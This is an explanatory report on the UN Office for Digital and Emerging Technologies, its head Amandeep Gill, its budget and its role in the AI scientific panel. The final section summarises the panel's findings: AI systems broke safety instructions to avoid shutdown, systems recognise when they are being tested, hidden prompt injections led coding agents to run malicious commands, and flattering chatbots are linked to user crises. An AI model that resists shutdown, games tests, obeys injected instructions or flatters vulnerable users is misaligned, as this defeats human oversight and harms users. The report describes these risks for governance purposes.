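# The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and its head, Amandeep Gill

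## How the UN came to have a technology envoy and then an office

The United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) is the part of the UN's staff that coordinates the organisation's work on digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI). It has existed since 1 January 2025. Its head is Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat whose full title is Under-Secretary-General and Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies (United Nations, *Leadership*). Gill reports to the Secretary-General, António Guterres, who is stepping down after a decade in the post (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). From 2022 to 2024 Gill held an earlier version of the job, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (Tech Envoy). ODET grew out of the envoy's small office.

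ODET belongs to the Secretariat, the part of the UN whose staff work under the Secretary-General. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have one vote each, approves the Secretariat's budget after hearing from an expert body, the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (here, the budget advisory committee). The specialised agencies, such as the International Telecommunication Union, the World Health Organization and UNESCO, which deals with education, science and culture, are outside the Secretariat. They have their own governing bodies, heads and budgets, and the Secretary-General cannot give them orders. They do much of the UN's digital work. The budget advisory committee's report on the plan for ODET, *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (United Nations, 2024), lists a dozen departments, agencies and other bodies already active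 in digital cooperation.

As an Under-Secretary-General, Gill ranks just below the Secretary-General and the deputy. The heads of the Secretariat's large departments hold the same rank, so he sits with them on the Secretary-General's senior leadership team even though his own staff is very small.

### An idea without a mandate

Guterres raised the idea of an envoy in the *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies* (2018), an internal plan for how UN bodies should use and respond to technologies such as AI, biotechnology and robotics. He wrote that he "may consider appointing a Technology Envoy" for a narrow purpose, "to facilitate meaningful interactions between the UN system and the technology industry". He also insisted that the UN's engagement with technology was "not a new mandate" (a mandate is a task that member states have assigned to the organisation). His caution is understandable,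 since a Secretary-General who takes up a new field unasked can expect some governments to object. In late 2024, UN officials told the UN's budget advisory committee that Guterres had "indicated his intention to appoint one" in the 2018 strategy, although he had written only that he might consider it.

In July 2018, according to the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* page, Guterres had also set up the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, a group of leaders from government, business and civil society. Gill co-led its secretariat. The panel's June 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, set out a far longer list of tasks for a possible envoy. ODET's history, on the United Nations' *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* page, quotes from that list. The envoy could look out for distant problems that lacked any governance, provide "light-touch coordination"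 among governments, companies and others, advise the Secretary-General, coordinate the digital work of UN entities and promote partnerships to build shared digital resources. The envoy could also work with governments and businesses to "support compliance with agreed norms". Guterres did not take up this last task, which would have made the envoy something close to a watchdog.

Guterres answered the panel on 11 June 2020 in the United Nations Road Map for Digital Cooperation. He described the existing arrangements as "highly complex and diffused but not necessarily effective", and argued that developing countries and small firms struggled to be heard because they had no common point of entry. He now said plainly that he intended to appoint an envoy in 2021. The envoy would advise the UN's senior leadership on trends in technology and act as an advocate and focal point for digital cooperation,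 so that governments, companies and civil society would have "a first port of call" in the UN. The job description did not include coordinating other UN bodies, and Guterres left the mapping of their digital work to the UN as a whole.

In the Road Map he also announced a plan for an advisory body on AI that would bring together governments, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society groups. He set up an advisory body on AI three years later, with Gill as a member.

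Member states went along with this in general terms. In their September 2020 declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, they pledged to "improve digital cooperation" and agreed that the UN could provide a platform for discussing it, but the envoy remained the Secretary-General's own project.

### The first envoy, and an office without one

In January 2021 Guterres announced that he had chosen Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond, a Chilean who had joined the UN in 1988, as Tech Envoy. Guterres had earlier made him responsible for carrying out the 2018 strategy as Assistant Secretary-General for Strategic Coordination, and Hochschild had then run the preparations for the UN's 75th anniversary. According to PassBlue's *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be Underway* (2021), a small digital unit attached to the anniversary office produced the Road Map. PassBlue also found that the unit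 had no formal directive and that it wrote the confidential proposal that led to Hochschild's new job. In this sense the Tech Envoy's office grew out of the temporary anniversary office, and three of the anniversary staff moved to it.

The appointment expanded the job well beyond giving advice and serving as a point of contact. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile as Envoy on Technology*, the envoy would lead the implementation of the whole Road Map while complementing the existing work of other UN bodies. The role still carried no power over those bodies' programmes.

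Within days, Guterres placed Hochschild on leave while UN investigators examined accusations of harassment and abuse of authority, according to Reuters' *UN chief puts technology envoy on leave over harassment inquiry* (2021). Hochschild denied any wrongdoing. Guterres dismissed him a year later. The UN's spokesman would not give reasons because the process was confidential, Lederer reported in *UN terminates tech chief after sexual harassment claims*.

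Some governments had also objected to the appointment because they thought Hochschild knew little about technology. One Western diplomat complained to PassBlue that the UN would normally have asked member states to put forward candidates. The Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, had written to Guterres in October 2020 to ask for technical expertise and a transparent appointment.

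For almost a year and a half the office worked without a permanent envoy. Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an Assistant Secretary-General in the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, led it as acting envoy. Donations from European countries and foundations paid for most of it, and in 2021 its budget ran only from February to December. PassBlue's sources thought either a candidate who brought funding or a General Assembly vote could make the post more secure.

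The office kept working through the interim period, which might have ended the post, and took on more coordination. In November 2021 the office and Spatolisano's department completed a survey of more than 40 UN entities, which had sent in over 500 entries on their digital activities. Staff also ran discussion groups on the Road Map's recommendations. The United Nations' *Update on Roadmap implementation* (2022) records that by July 2022 they were preparing for the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that Guterres had proposed to member states.

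### Gill's record before 2022

Guterres appointed Gill on 10 June 2022, according to the United Nations' *Highlights of the Noon Briefing by Stephane Dujarric* (2022), and Gill took up the post in mid-July. The official notice, the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Amandeep Singh Gill of India Envoy on Technology*, lists his qualifications but no new duties for the envoy.

Gill studied electronics and electrical communications at Panjab University in Chandigarh and joined India's diplomatic service in 1992. He served in Tehran, Colombo and Geneva, and worked on disarmament, strategic technologies and international security. From 2016 to 2018 he was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the forum in Geneva where states negotiate arms control agreements. During those years he also took part in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a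 target without a further human decision. According to the official notice, he "helped secure" recommendations on AI in such weapons, which the participating states accepted by consensus in 2017 and 2018. His doctorate, from King's College London, is on "nuclear learning in multilateral forums", which roughly means how negotiating about nuclear weapons changes governments' understanding of them.

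Gill then served as executive director of the panel's secretariat until August 2019, and helped deliver the report that outlined the job he would hold three years later. In 2020 he contributed to UNESCO's draft recommendation on the ethics of AI. When Guterres appointed him, he was running the International Digital Health and AI Research Collaborative (I-DAIR), a project hosted by the Geneva Graduate Institute, where he taught as a professor of practice. The institute's *UN Secretary-General Appoints Professor Amandeep Singh Gill as his Envoy on Technology* (2022) says I-DAIR aimed to promote "inclusive, impactful and responsible" research on AI and digital technology for health.

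All of this comes from employers' announcements, which are unlikely to mention failures. "Helped secure", for instance, doesn't specify how much one ambassador contributed to a consensus among many governments. But Gill's record does answer the complaints of 2021 fairly well. He had a technical degree, had spent years on the diplomacy of weapons and AI, and knew the panel's proposals from his work for the panel. He was not the strong European voice for regulation that some governments had hoped for.

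Gill's earlier career may partly explain his later ideas, though this is inference and the biographies don't make these connections. Someone who wrote a thesis on how governments learn in negotiating forums might well favour a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue, where governments can study common evidence before they argue about rules. He may have learned patience with non-binding texts from the weapons talks, which moved by consensus and ended in recommendations. I-DAIR's aim of inclusive research is also close to the later emphasis on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, data, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI.

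The dates are a problem for this reading. Guterres had announced a plan for an AI advisory body two years before Gill became envoy, and gave capacity-building as one of the reasons for it. Gill may have had some influence even then, since the Road Map responded to the report of the panel whose secretariat he had helped to lead, but the published documents don't show how much. His career may explain why these ideas suited him, but it is poor evidence that they began with him.

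### From an envoy to an office

Until the end of 2024 the envoy's authority came from the Secretary-General alone. Guterres announced the post in a report, chose its first holder, suspended and dismissed him, and chose his successor, none of which required a General Assembly vote. This made the post quick to set up but fragile, because a later Secretary-General could have let it lapse just as easily, and donors could have stopped paying.

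In September 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact and in it asked for an office to take over the envoy's activities and resources. Guterres then proposed ODET, the budget advisory committee reported on the proposal on 16 December, and the Assembly decided on it on 24 December. The Assembly adopted the UN's 2025 budget without a vote the same day, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development. A note in the United Nations digital library gives resolution 79/258 as the new office's legal basis.

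The move from envoy to office changed the source of authority more than the duties. The United Nations' press release announcing ODET, *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025), lists five functions. Three continue the envoy's work: advising the leadership, acting as a focal point, and bringing governments and others together to discuss policy. The other two are coordinating across the UN system and supporting the Compact's implementation. The envoy's office was already coordinating in practice, as the 2021 survey shows, but it did so on the Secretary-General's authority. ODET does so with the approval of the member states, which also govern the agencies it has to coordinate.

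The budget advisory committee recommended moving six existing posts, including Gill's, from voluntary contributions to the regular budget, which all member states must pay into. Having posts in that budget makes an office harder to close. It also makes the office easier to inspect, because the Secretary-General has to justify the posts to the General Assembly, which can refuse them.

Gill holds his position because Guterres chose him and the Assembly approved the office he leads. A new Secretary-General takes over on 1 January 2027 (Schoemaker, 2026, *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*). That person can presumably pick a different head for ODET, as Guterres picked Hochschild and then Gill, but closing the office would mean going back to the governments that approved it.

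## What the office may do, and its money and staff

UN ODET's website gives some practical detail about the office's five broad functions. The office advises UN leaders on technologies such as AI and quantum computing, and does policy research to support that advice. As focal point, it is where a government, company or campaign group can go when it doesn't know which of dozens of UN bodies to approach. It supports existing policy discussions such as the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy that doesn't negotiate rules. It coordinates the UN's own bodies by helping them set up joint programmes. For the Global Digital Compact, it maps how governments' commitments are to be carried out, tracks endorsements, and keeps the work in line with the twenty-year review of an earlier UN agreement, the World Summit on the Information Society.

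None of this lets the office make rules, set technical standards or inspect companies. But nobody can say in advance what falls outside its remit, because governments asked for a flexible name and mandate so that the office could keep up with the field. When the budget advisory committee asked what "emerging technologies" were, Secretariat officials replied that the UN had no single definition, and described them in general terms by their novelty, uncertainty and unrealised potential.

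### What coordination means

In the Compact, governments asked for an office "to facilitate system-wide coordination, working closely with existing mechanisms" (United Nations, *Follow-up and review action 10*). Coordination here means getting separately governed bodies to tell one another what they are doing, notice where they overlap, and plan or raise money together if they choose. It doesn't include making decisions for them. The Secretariat told the budget advisory committee that the office would do "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight", according to the United Nations report on the founding plan.

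If the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO were both planning similar AI courses for officials in developing countries, ODET could ask each agency about its plans, as the envoy's office did across the UN in its 2021 survey. It could point out the overlap, invite the two teams to a meeting, and suggest that they run a joint course with money from the Digital Cooperation Fund, which supports joint UN projects. It could also include both courses in its map of work on the Compact, where governments could see the duplication. If the agencies still disagreed, Gill could take the matter to the Secretary-General, who could raise it at the Chief Executives Board, where the heads of the UN and its agencies meet.

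ODET can't order ITU to drop its course, rewrite the syllabus, or move staff or money to UNESCO's course, and it can't insist on a reply. Inside the Secretariat, Gill has to persuade department heads of his own rank, although there the Secretary-General can settle a dispute by giving an instruction.

AI is an especially awkward field for a new coordinator because the UN has had an Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence since 2020, and ITU and UNESCO provide its secretariat. In the example of the two courses, the natural place to raise the overlap would be this group, which the two agencies run themselves.

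Facilitation is easier when both sides have something to gain and neither has to give up a project or a budget, as in ODET's planned work with the UN's Technology Bank for the Least Developed Countries. In 2024 Gill and the bank's head agreed to work together more closely. The bank already assesses which technologies the poorest countries need. Under ODET's plans for 2025 to 2027, the two bodies would use these assessments to look for opportunities to transfer technology and to apply AI to scientific research in those countries.

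### The founding budget

Guterres asked for $2,691,700 for the office's first year and $3,436,900 for its second. The request covered 16 posts. Ten were new, and donors had been paying for the other six, which he wanted to move to the regular budget. He planned six posts in Gill's own office in New York, seven in a policy and research section, mostly in New York, and three in a Geneva unit for coordinating the UN system.

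The committee advised against all ten new posts. It wanted a clearer explanation of what the policy section would do and of the office's coordinating role before the office grew. It preferred to begin with the six existing posts and reassess the office's needs in the next budget. It also advised cutting the requests for travel and consultants by 10 per cent and refusing $115,100 to alter office space in New York.

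The Assembly largely took this advice. The United Nations' *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024), the draft of resolution 79/258, provides $1,543,000 for the office and includes the six conversions. The same part of the resolution creates seven posts to carry out the Pact for the Future, the wider agreement to which the Compact is annexed, but those posts are in political affairs, not ODET.

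Guterres's staffing plan left the coordination unit with one post, its team leader in Geneva. This was a very modest start, since coordination was one of the main reasons governments had given for creating the office.

### Donors and staff before 2025

The Secretariat gave the committee a list of voluntary contributions to the envoy's office from January 2021 to 20 November 2024, with a stated total of $5,271,782.

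| Donor | Amount (US dollars) |
|---|---:|
| European Union | 1,794,475 |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | 1,500,000 |
| Digital Cooperation Fund, through the UN Development Programme | 583,938 |
| Japan | 321,197 |
| UN Children's Fund | 274,268 |
| Switzerland | 200,000 |
| United Kingdom | 194,693 |
| Gates Foundation | 93,458 |
| International Organisation of La Francophonie (French-speaking countries) | 39,752 |

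None of the listed donors is a technology company. The nine amounts add up to about $270,000 less than the stated total. Whichever total is used, the European Union and the McGovern Foundation, an American charity that funds work on AI and data, together gave more than 60 per cent. If either had withdrawn, the office would have had to find a replacement quickly or shrink.

The donations averaged roughly $1.4 million a year over nearly four years, slightly less than the Assembly approved for 2025. The regular budget therefore gave the office steadier money, but not much more of it. The office would grow substantially only if donors kept giving on top of the regular budget, and the Secretariat didn't assume they would. It told the committee that it would ask existing donors whether to continue or end their agreements, and that the new office would draw up a fundraising strategy.

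At the end of November 2024 the envoy's office had 11 positions, two of them vacant. The nine people in post were Gill, from India, and colleagues from Switzerland, El Salvador, Germany, Ecuador, the United States, South Korea and Italy. Three were junior professional officers, who are early-career staff usually sponsored by governments. The six posts that moved to the regular budget have the same grades as those of Gill and the other five staff. The junior officers and the two vacancies stayed outside it, so the regular-budget figures cover the posts with secure funding and may not include everyone who works there.

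### The 2026 budget and the UN80 cuts

Guterres tried again in May 2025, naming ODET in his foreword to the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) as one of the places where he wanted to spend more. He asked for three additional posts, two at P-4 and one at P-3 (UN professional grades rise from P-1 to P-5, with directors above them). The additions came to $341,000, and he proposed to offset part of this by spending less on consultants.

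By then the Secretary-General had launched UN80, a programme of reforms and savings, in a year when the UN was short of cash. In September he sent the Assembly a much smaller budget for the whole Secretariat. The office's figures come from the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025).

| | 2025, approved | 2026, proposed in May 2025 | 2026, revised in September 2025 |
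|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Posts (number) | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Cost of posts | $1,290,900 | $1,617,800 | $1,492,000 |
| Travel | $133,100 | $133,100 | $38,100 |
| Consultants | $105,900 | $40,200 | $0 |
| Contractual services | $44,800 | $50,700 | $25,000 |
| Other costs | $48,500 | $56,700 | $56,700 |
| Total | $1,623,200 | $1,898,500 | $1,611,800 |

The 2025 total is about $80,000 higher than the sum in the resolution, probably because the UN adjusts its budgets for inflation and exchange rates.

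The September revision cut the May request for ODET by 15.1 per cent. This left the office only 0.7 per cent below its 2025 budget, while Guterres proposed to cut the regular budget as a whole by 15.1 per cent. Most of what UN80 cut from the office was planned growth, but the cuts still affected things that a coordinating office needs. The travel budget fell by more than two thirds, the office lost its only administrative assistant post, and Guterres expected it to hold fewer substantive meetings and to move them online where it could.

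In December the Assembly refused ODET one more post, at the junior P-2 grade. The decision is one line in the United Nations' draft resolution *Questions relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), which the Assembly adopted on 30 December, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The post appears to be the P-3 that Guterres had downgraded in September. If the Assembly accepted the rest of his plan for the office, ODET has seven regular-budget posts in 2026: Gill's, one senior officer's, three at the middle grade and two junior ones. The UN Youth Office, another small office in the same part of the budget, was due to have 16.

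The UN can't always spend the money it has approved, because many governments pay their contributions late. By March 2025 the Secretariat was planning to hold back about $600 million, around 17 per cent, to avoid running out of cash. It also restricted hiring. This would affect a new office with posts to fill sooner than an established one.

ODET's founding plan placed posts only in New York and Geneva, but the office now lists a third location in Valencia, Spain, where it has its AI Governance for Humanity Lab. The budget tables divide spending by type, not place, so they don't show who pays for the lab. But the revised 2026 plan included nothing for consultants and $25,000 for contractual services, which would cover little of a lab's running costs. Spain or another outside donor is a more likely source of most of the money.

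### The dispute over duplication

The budget advisory committee asked for a comprehensive map of the UN's existing coordination bodies and the gaps between them, so that ODET could avoid "duplication and overlap".

It had reason to ask, because the UN already has several coordination bodies. The Secretariat's own list has five: the Chief Executives Board, which dates from 1946; the Board's committee on programmes; a group on the information society, with 39 member agencies and ITU as its main secretariat; a group on science and technology for development, with 47 member agencies; and a working group on AI. The Internet Governance Forum also gives governments, companies and civil society a place to talk. On this view, ODET adds yet another coordinator, and puts it in New York when many of the agencies concerned work from Geneva. Because the office reports to the Secretary-General, it might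 also draw decisions towards New York, even without any formal power to make them.

The Secretariat replied that no existing body had a broad enough mandate to coordinate work on the whole Compact and represent the UN on it. It said ODET would be an "honest broker" among the agencies. Officials added that the Compact didn't seek to centralise digital cooperation and recognised that the UN's digital work was spread across many bodies. They also cited two earlier mapping exercises, the 2021 survey and a May 2023 policy brief by Guterres, as evidence that the envoy's office knew the field.

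The argument about breadth is fairly convincing. The specialist groups each cover only part of the Compact, which ranges from internet access to data and AI governance. The Chief Executives Board covers everything the UN does, so it can hardly follow digital policy closely. The mapping exercises are weaker evidence. In the 2023 brief, Guterres found overlaps among existing bodies, and adding another doesn't obviously reduce them. The committee knew about both exercises and still wanted a proper map.

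The overlap is harder to dismiss in policy discussions than in coordination. ODET says its work strengthens the Internet Governance Forum. Even so, it could compete with the Forum for the time of ministers, company staff and campaigners if it also helps to run new meetings. Small delegations would find extra meetings the hardest to attend, although the Secretariat expected them to benefit most from a single point of contact.

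The office's small staff is more reassuring about centralisation than the Secretariat's promises, because six or seven people can't take over the digital work of a dozen agencies and departments. They can still tilt that work towards New York, where five of the six founding posts were based. The Secretariat had called a stronger presence in Geneva "vital", but the three additional Geneva posts it wanted were among those the committee advised against. Some governments had also asked for a presence in the global South, and the committee wanted one in the UN's regional economic commissions. The office has since added a third location, in Spain.

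### Gill's post after Guterres

When Guterres leaves at the end of December 2026, Gill's post will stay in the regular budget, whoever holds it. But the next Secretary-General might decide that the office doesn't need a full-time head at the rank of Under-Secretary-General.

In the resolution that refused ODET a junior post, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to add new tasks to existing senior posts rather than keep creating new ones, including by having one official hold two jobs ("double-hatting"). It also asked for closer cooperation among the entities in section 1 of the budget, which include ODET, and for proposals to markedly reduce the number of senior posts, or regrade them, in the 2028 budget.

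The 2028 budget will probably be the first that the new Secretary-General prepares from the start. The United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)* page already lists the proposals for 2027, including those for section 1. The Assembly approved the last two budgets in the final days of December, and if it does so again, the 2027 budget will be settled before the new Secretary-General arrives. Governments are also due to hold a high-level review of the Compact during 2027, so they will be judging the office's work at about the time its senior post comes up for discussion.

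A post like this can easily fail before it reaches the regular budget. Guterres also wanted a Special Envoy for Future Generations, at the rank of Under-Secretary-General, with an office of five posts costing $1,062,800 in 2026. The budget advisory committee didn't agree to the senior post, and Guterres withdrew the whole request, although he still thought an envoy was the best arrangement. ODET's senior post is already in the regular budget, and removing it would need a decision by the Assembly. But the Under-Secretary-General has only about six regular-budget colleagues, so the post is an obvious candidate for a lower grade or for being held by someone who also has another UN job.

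The case for keeping Gill's rank is that the office lacks other powers. He can't give the agencies orders and has little money to offer them, so he depends on their heads being willing to talk to him. A more junior official would have the same five functions but would probably find it harder to reach the agency heads.

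## The office's part in the advisory body, the Compact and the scientific panel

Gill and his staff can't give orders, but they can influence what the UN does by proposing ideas, bringing together the people who will discuss them, drafting papers or running a secretariat. The Secretary-General or the member states usually make the decisions. UN officials don't always distinguish these roles when they describe where something came from. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the scientific panel on AI "the direct product of a recommendation" by an expert advisory body. Guterres, in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, called it "a direct response to the mandate given by Member States". Both accounts are partly right, and Gill's office had some part in the work behind both the recommendation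 and the mandate.

### The advisory body

Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. After an open call and nominations from governments, he chose its 39 members from companies, universities, governments and civil society. The General Assembly had no vote on the members.

Gill was a member of the advisory body, according to his UN biography, so he had a say in its conclusions while also heading the office that supported it. The office's timeline, on the UN's *News and Resources* page, lists a three-day meeting in Geneva in March 2024, when the members also met several UN agencies, and a two-day meeting in Singapore in May, where they worked on their recommendations.

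*Governing AI for Humanity*, the body's final report of 19 September 2024, recommends an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for AI standards, a network for capacity-building, a global fund for AI, a framework for governing AI training data, and an AI office in the Secretariat.

The last of these would have made an office much like Gill's more secure, so he had an obvious interest in it. The report doesn't attribute proposals to individual members, so it doesn't show whether he pressed for the office or kept out of the discussion.

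The members wanted a light office that would report to the Secretary-General and rely on existing UN bodies where it could. It would have dealt only with AI, supporting the other six proposals, keeping in touch with companies and researchers, and advising Guterres. ODET, the office that governments created, does similar work on AI but also has to follow up the rest of the Compact, which makes its subject much wider. It started with only six regular-budget posts.

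The advisory body also considered recommending an international AI agency but decided against it at that stage. Its members wrote that governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. Neither ODET nor the scientific panel has such powers.

### The Global Digital Compact

Governments negotiated the Compact among themselves, with Sweden and Zambia leading the talks. Guterres had set out his proposals in his policy brief of May 2023. Gill's office lists the brief among its publications, which suggests his staff worked on it. But the brief came out under Guterres's name, and governments were free to ignore it.

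Guterres proposed an advisory body on AI and created it on his own authority before governments had finished negotiating the Compact. He also suggested convening an annual Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up the Compact. Governments left the forum out and relied on existing meetings and a review by the General Assembly.

Member states went further on AI than the brief did. In paragraph 56 of the Compact, they decided to establish a scientific panel within the UN and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which would meet alongside existing UN conferences. In paragraph 63, they asked the Secretary-General to propose ways to fund AI capacity-building through voluntary contributions, taking into account the advisory body's idea of a global fund. They didn't create the fund or promise any money.

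Paragraph 72 dealt with Gill's own office. A new office had not been among the brief's main proposals, so the Secretariat gained something extra from the negotiation. According to the United Nations page on the paragraph, governments asked Guterres to consult them and then submit a proposal detailing the office's functions, structure, location, resources and staffing, and how its mandate would come up for renewal. Governments therefore kept the final decision, and three months later they refused most of the posts he wanted.

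The advisory body's final report probably had little direct effect on the Compact's text. It came out three days before governments adopted the Compact, and the negotiators' drafts had included the panel and the dialogue since April. The body's interim report of December 2023, which called for regular scientific assessments of AI, had more time to influence the drafts. France and Canada had already proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Gill's office helped to advance the idea, but it didn't originate it and had no vote on whether to adopt it.

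### Founding the scientific panel

The Compact left the panel's details to a second negotiation, which Spain and Costa Rica led. That negotiation ended on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

Governments set narrow limits on the panel, which may not deal with military AI. Its 40 members serve for three years. They assess existing research and write one summary report a year, which has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. UN employees can't serve, so Gill can't sit on the panel, although he could sit on the advisory body while his office supported it. The Assembly may reconsider the terms of both the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Compact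 in 2027.

Who would staff the new bodies was a delicate question. In February, the United Nations (2025) published a starting paper for the talks that provided for a secretariat for the Dialogue "located within the UN". In the final resolution, governments only asked the Secretary-General to arrange "appropriate Secretariat support" for the panel and the Dialogue, within existing resources and drawing on the whole UN system, including its inter-agency working group on AI.

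Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, gives a reason for this wording in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke recalls that governments were unwilling to give the secretariat to ODET. UN bodies were competing for mandates and donors' money, and governments wanted them to handle the panel's logistics without advising on its procedures or the content of its reports. This is one negotiator's account, but it is consistent with the text.

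Gill got the job of coordinating the secretariat anyway, as Guterres told the panel at its first meeting in March 2026, in remarks the UN published. Guterres was entitled to decide this because the Assembly had left the arrangements to him and hadn't excluded ODET. Still, this is the clearest case of the office ending up with a larger role than some of the negotiators had intended.

### Choosing the 40 members

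Guterres opened the call for candidates on 25 September 2025, and it closed on 31 October. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. ITU, ODET and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, as Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, and he then recommended 40 names. On 4 February 2026 he and Gill told journalists that the list was going to the Assembly, as reported in Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026).

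The Assembly appointed all 40 on 12 February by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. About 70 countries didn't vote. The decision was formally the Assembly's, but governments voted on a complete list, after Guterres and the three reviewing bodies had passed over more than 2,500 people. The review gave ODET more influence over the panel's membership than the vote alone would suggest, though it shared that role with two agencies and Guterres made the final decision on the list.

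The UN press release *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises objections from several governments. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also criticised "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to the Inquirer. Ukraine's delegate had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, citing links to Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Britain supported the panel but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

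Other governments defended the selection. Mexico's delegate praised the diligence behind it and its "solid balance" of disciplines and regions. The Group of 77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries, welcomed the list and repeated that selection should be "transparent, inclusive, and merit-based". The UN's published criteria are expertise, an interdisciplinary outlook, and balance between regions and between men and women, with due consideration for governments' nominations. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, from all five of the UN's regional groups.

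These replies address complaints about who was chosen better than complaints about how. The FAQ doesn't explain how the reviewers scored candidates or weighed expertise against nationality. Ukraine's objection is also hard for outsiders to assess, because the resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures. The same is true of any concern about the four members who, by Oweke's count, have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

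On 3 March the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. The resolution required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

### The secretariat and the panel's independence

The panel's first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), names the people who supported it.

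| Task | People | Where they work |
|---|---:|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | ODET (Gill) |
| Coordination and support | 3 | ODET |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | ODET |
| Communications | 3 | ODET |
| Editing and drafting support | 3 | United Nations University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), human rights office (2), industrial development organisation (1), peace operations (1) |

Gill and eight of his colleagues are on the list. That is more people than ODET's regular budget appears to cover, so some are presumably paid from other funds or on loan. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or help in kind, and the secretariat acknowledges that the panel couldn't have done its work without them.

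The main protection for the panel's independence is that the three people who helped with drafting are employed by the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching institution, and answer to the panel on content. They must keep to the secretariat's timetable and share their work with it, so ODET staff may see text before publication. Panel members have promised, under the UN's rules for outside experts, not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. According to the FAQ, the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and the panel's findings need no UN approval.

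This should stop ODET from ordering a change to a finding. It does less to limit the influence of the people who organise meetings and set deadlines, especially over a group in a hurry. The 40 members had one three-day meeting in person, in Madrid in April, and more than 60 online before the report came out. They also started without rules of procedure, because governments couldn't agree on detailed ones.

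The panel speaks favourably of two projects close to the UN's interests. It says the Global Fund on AI, which Guterres has proposed, "may help" countries share the cost of developing AI. It also calls a UN platform "one promising option" for continuing talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. There's no evidence that ODET suggested either passage, and the panel's members may simply agree with them. But published drafts or minutes would let readers see how the passages came to be included.

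### The July 2026 report

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026). The preliminary report's main finding on risk is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to test or control it. The panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested and could produce misleading results, which weakens the tests that governments would need to rely on.

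Some of the risks are already practical. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can be attacked through the material they read. Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. AI is also finding old flaws in important software, which helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

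The panel gives a lot of space to current harms. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. The panel links chatbots that flatter and agree with vulnerable users to severe mental health crises, including some deaths, and cites lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides. It also worries about concentrated power, since the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has another 15 per cent.

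The panel is less certain about other dangers. AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, for instance, but the panel couldn't say how large the resulting risk is. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for firm evidence may be too late to act.

At the launch, journalists asked why the panel hadn't recommended an international body to examine new models before release. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to present evidence. An AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had spent years describing climate science without getting enough action. Bengio cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as a reason to keep science and policy apart, and said the Dialogue was the place for governments to seek agreement.

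The panel doesn't always keep to this. It takes some broad policy positions, writing that companies need "legal incentives" to build safer systems and that the most urgent change in governance is to regulate the design of systems that persuade people rather than individual pieces of content.

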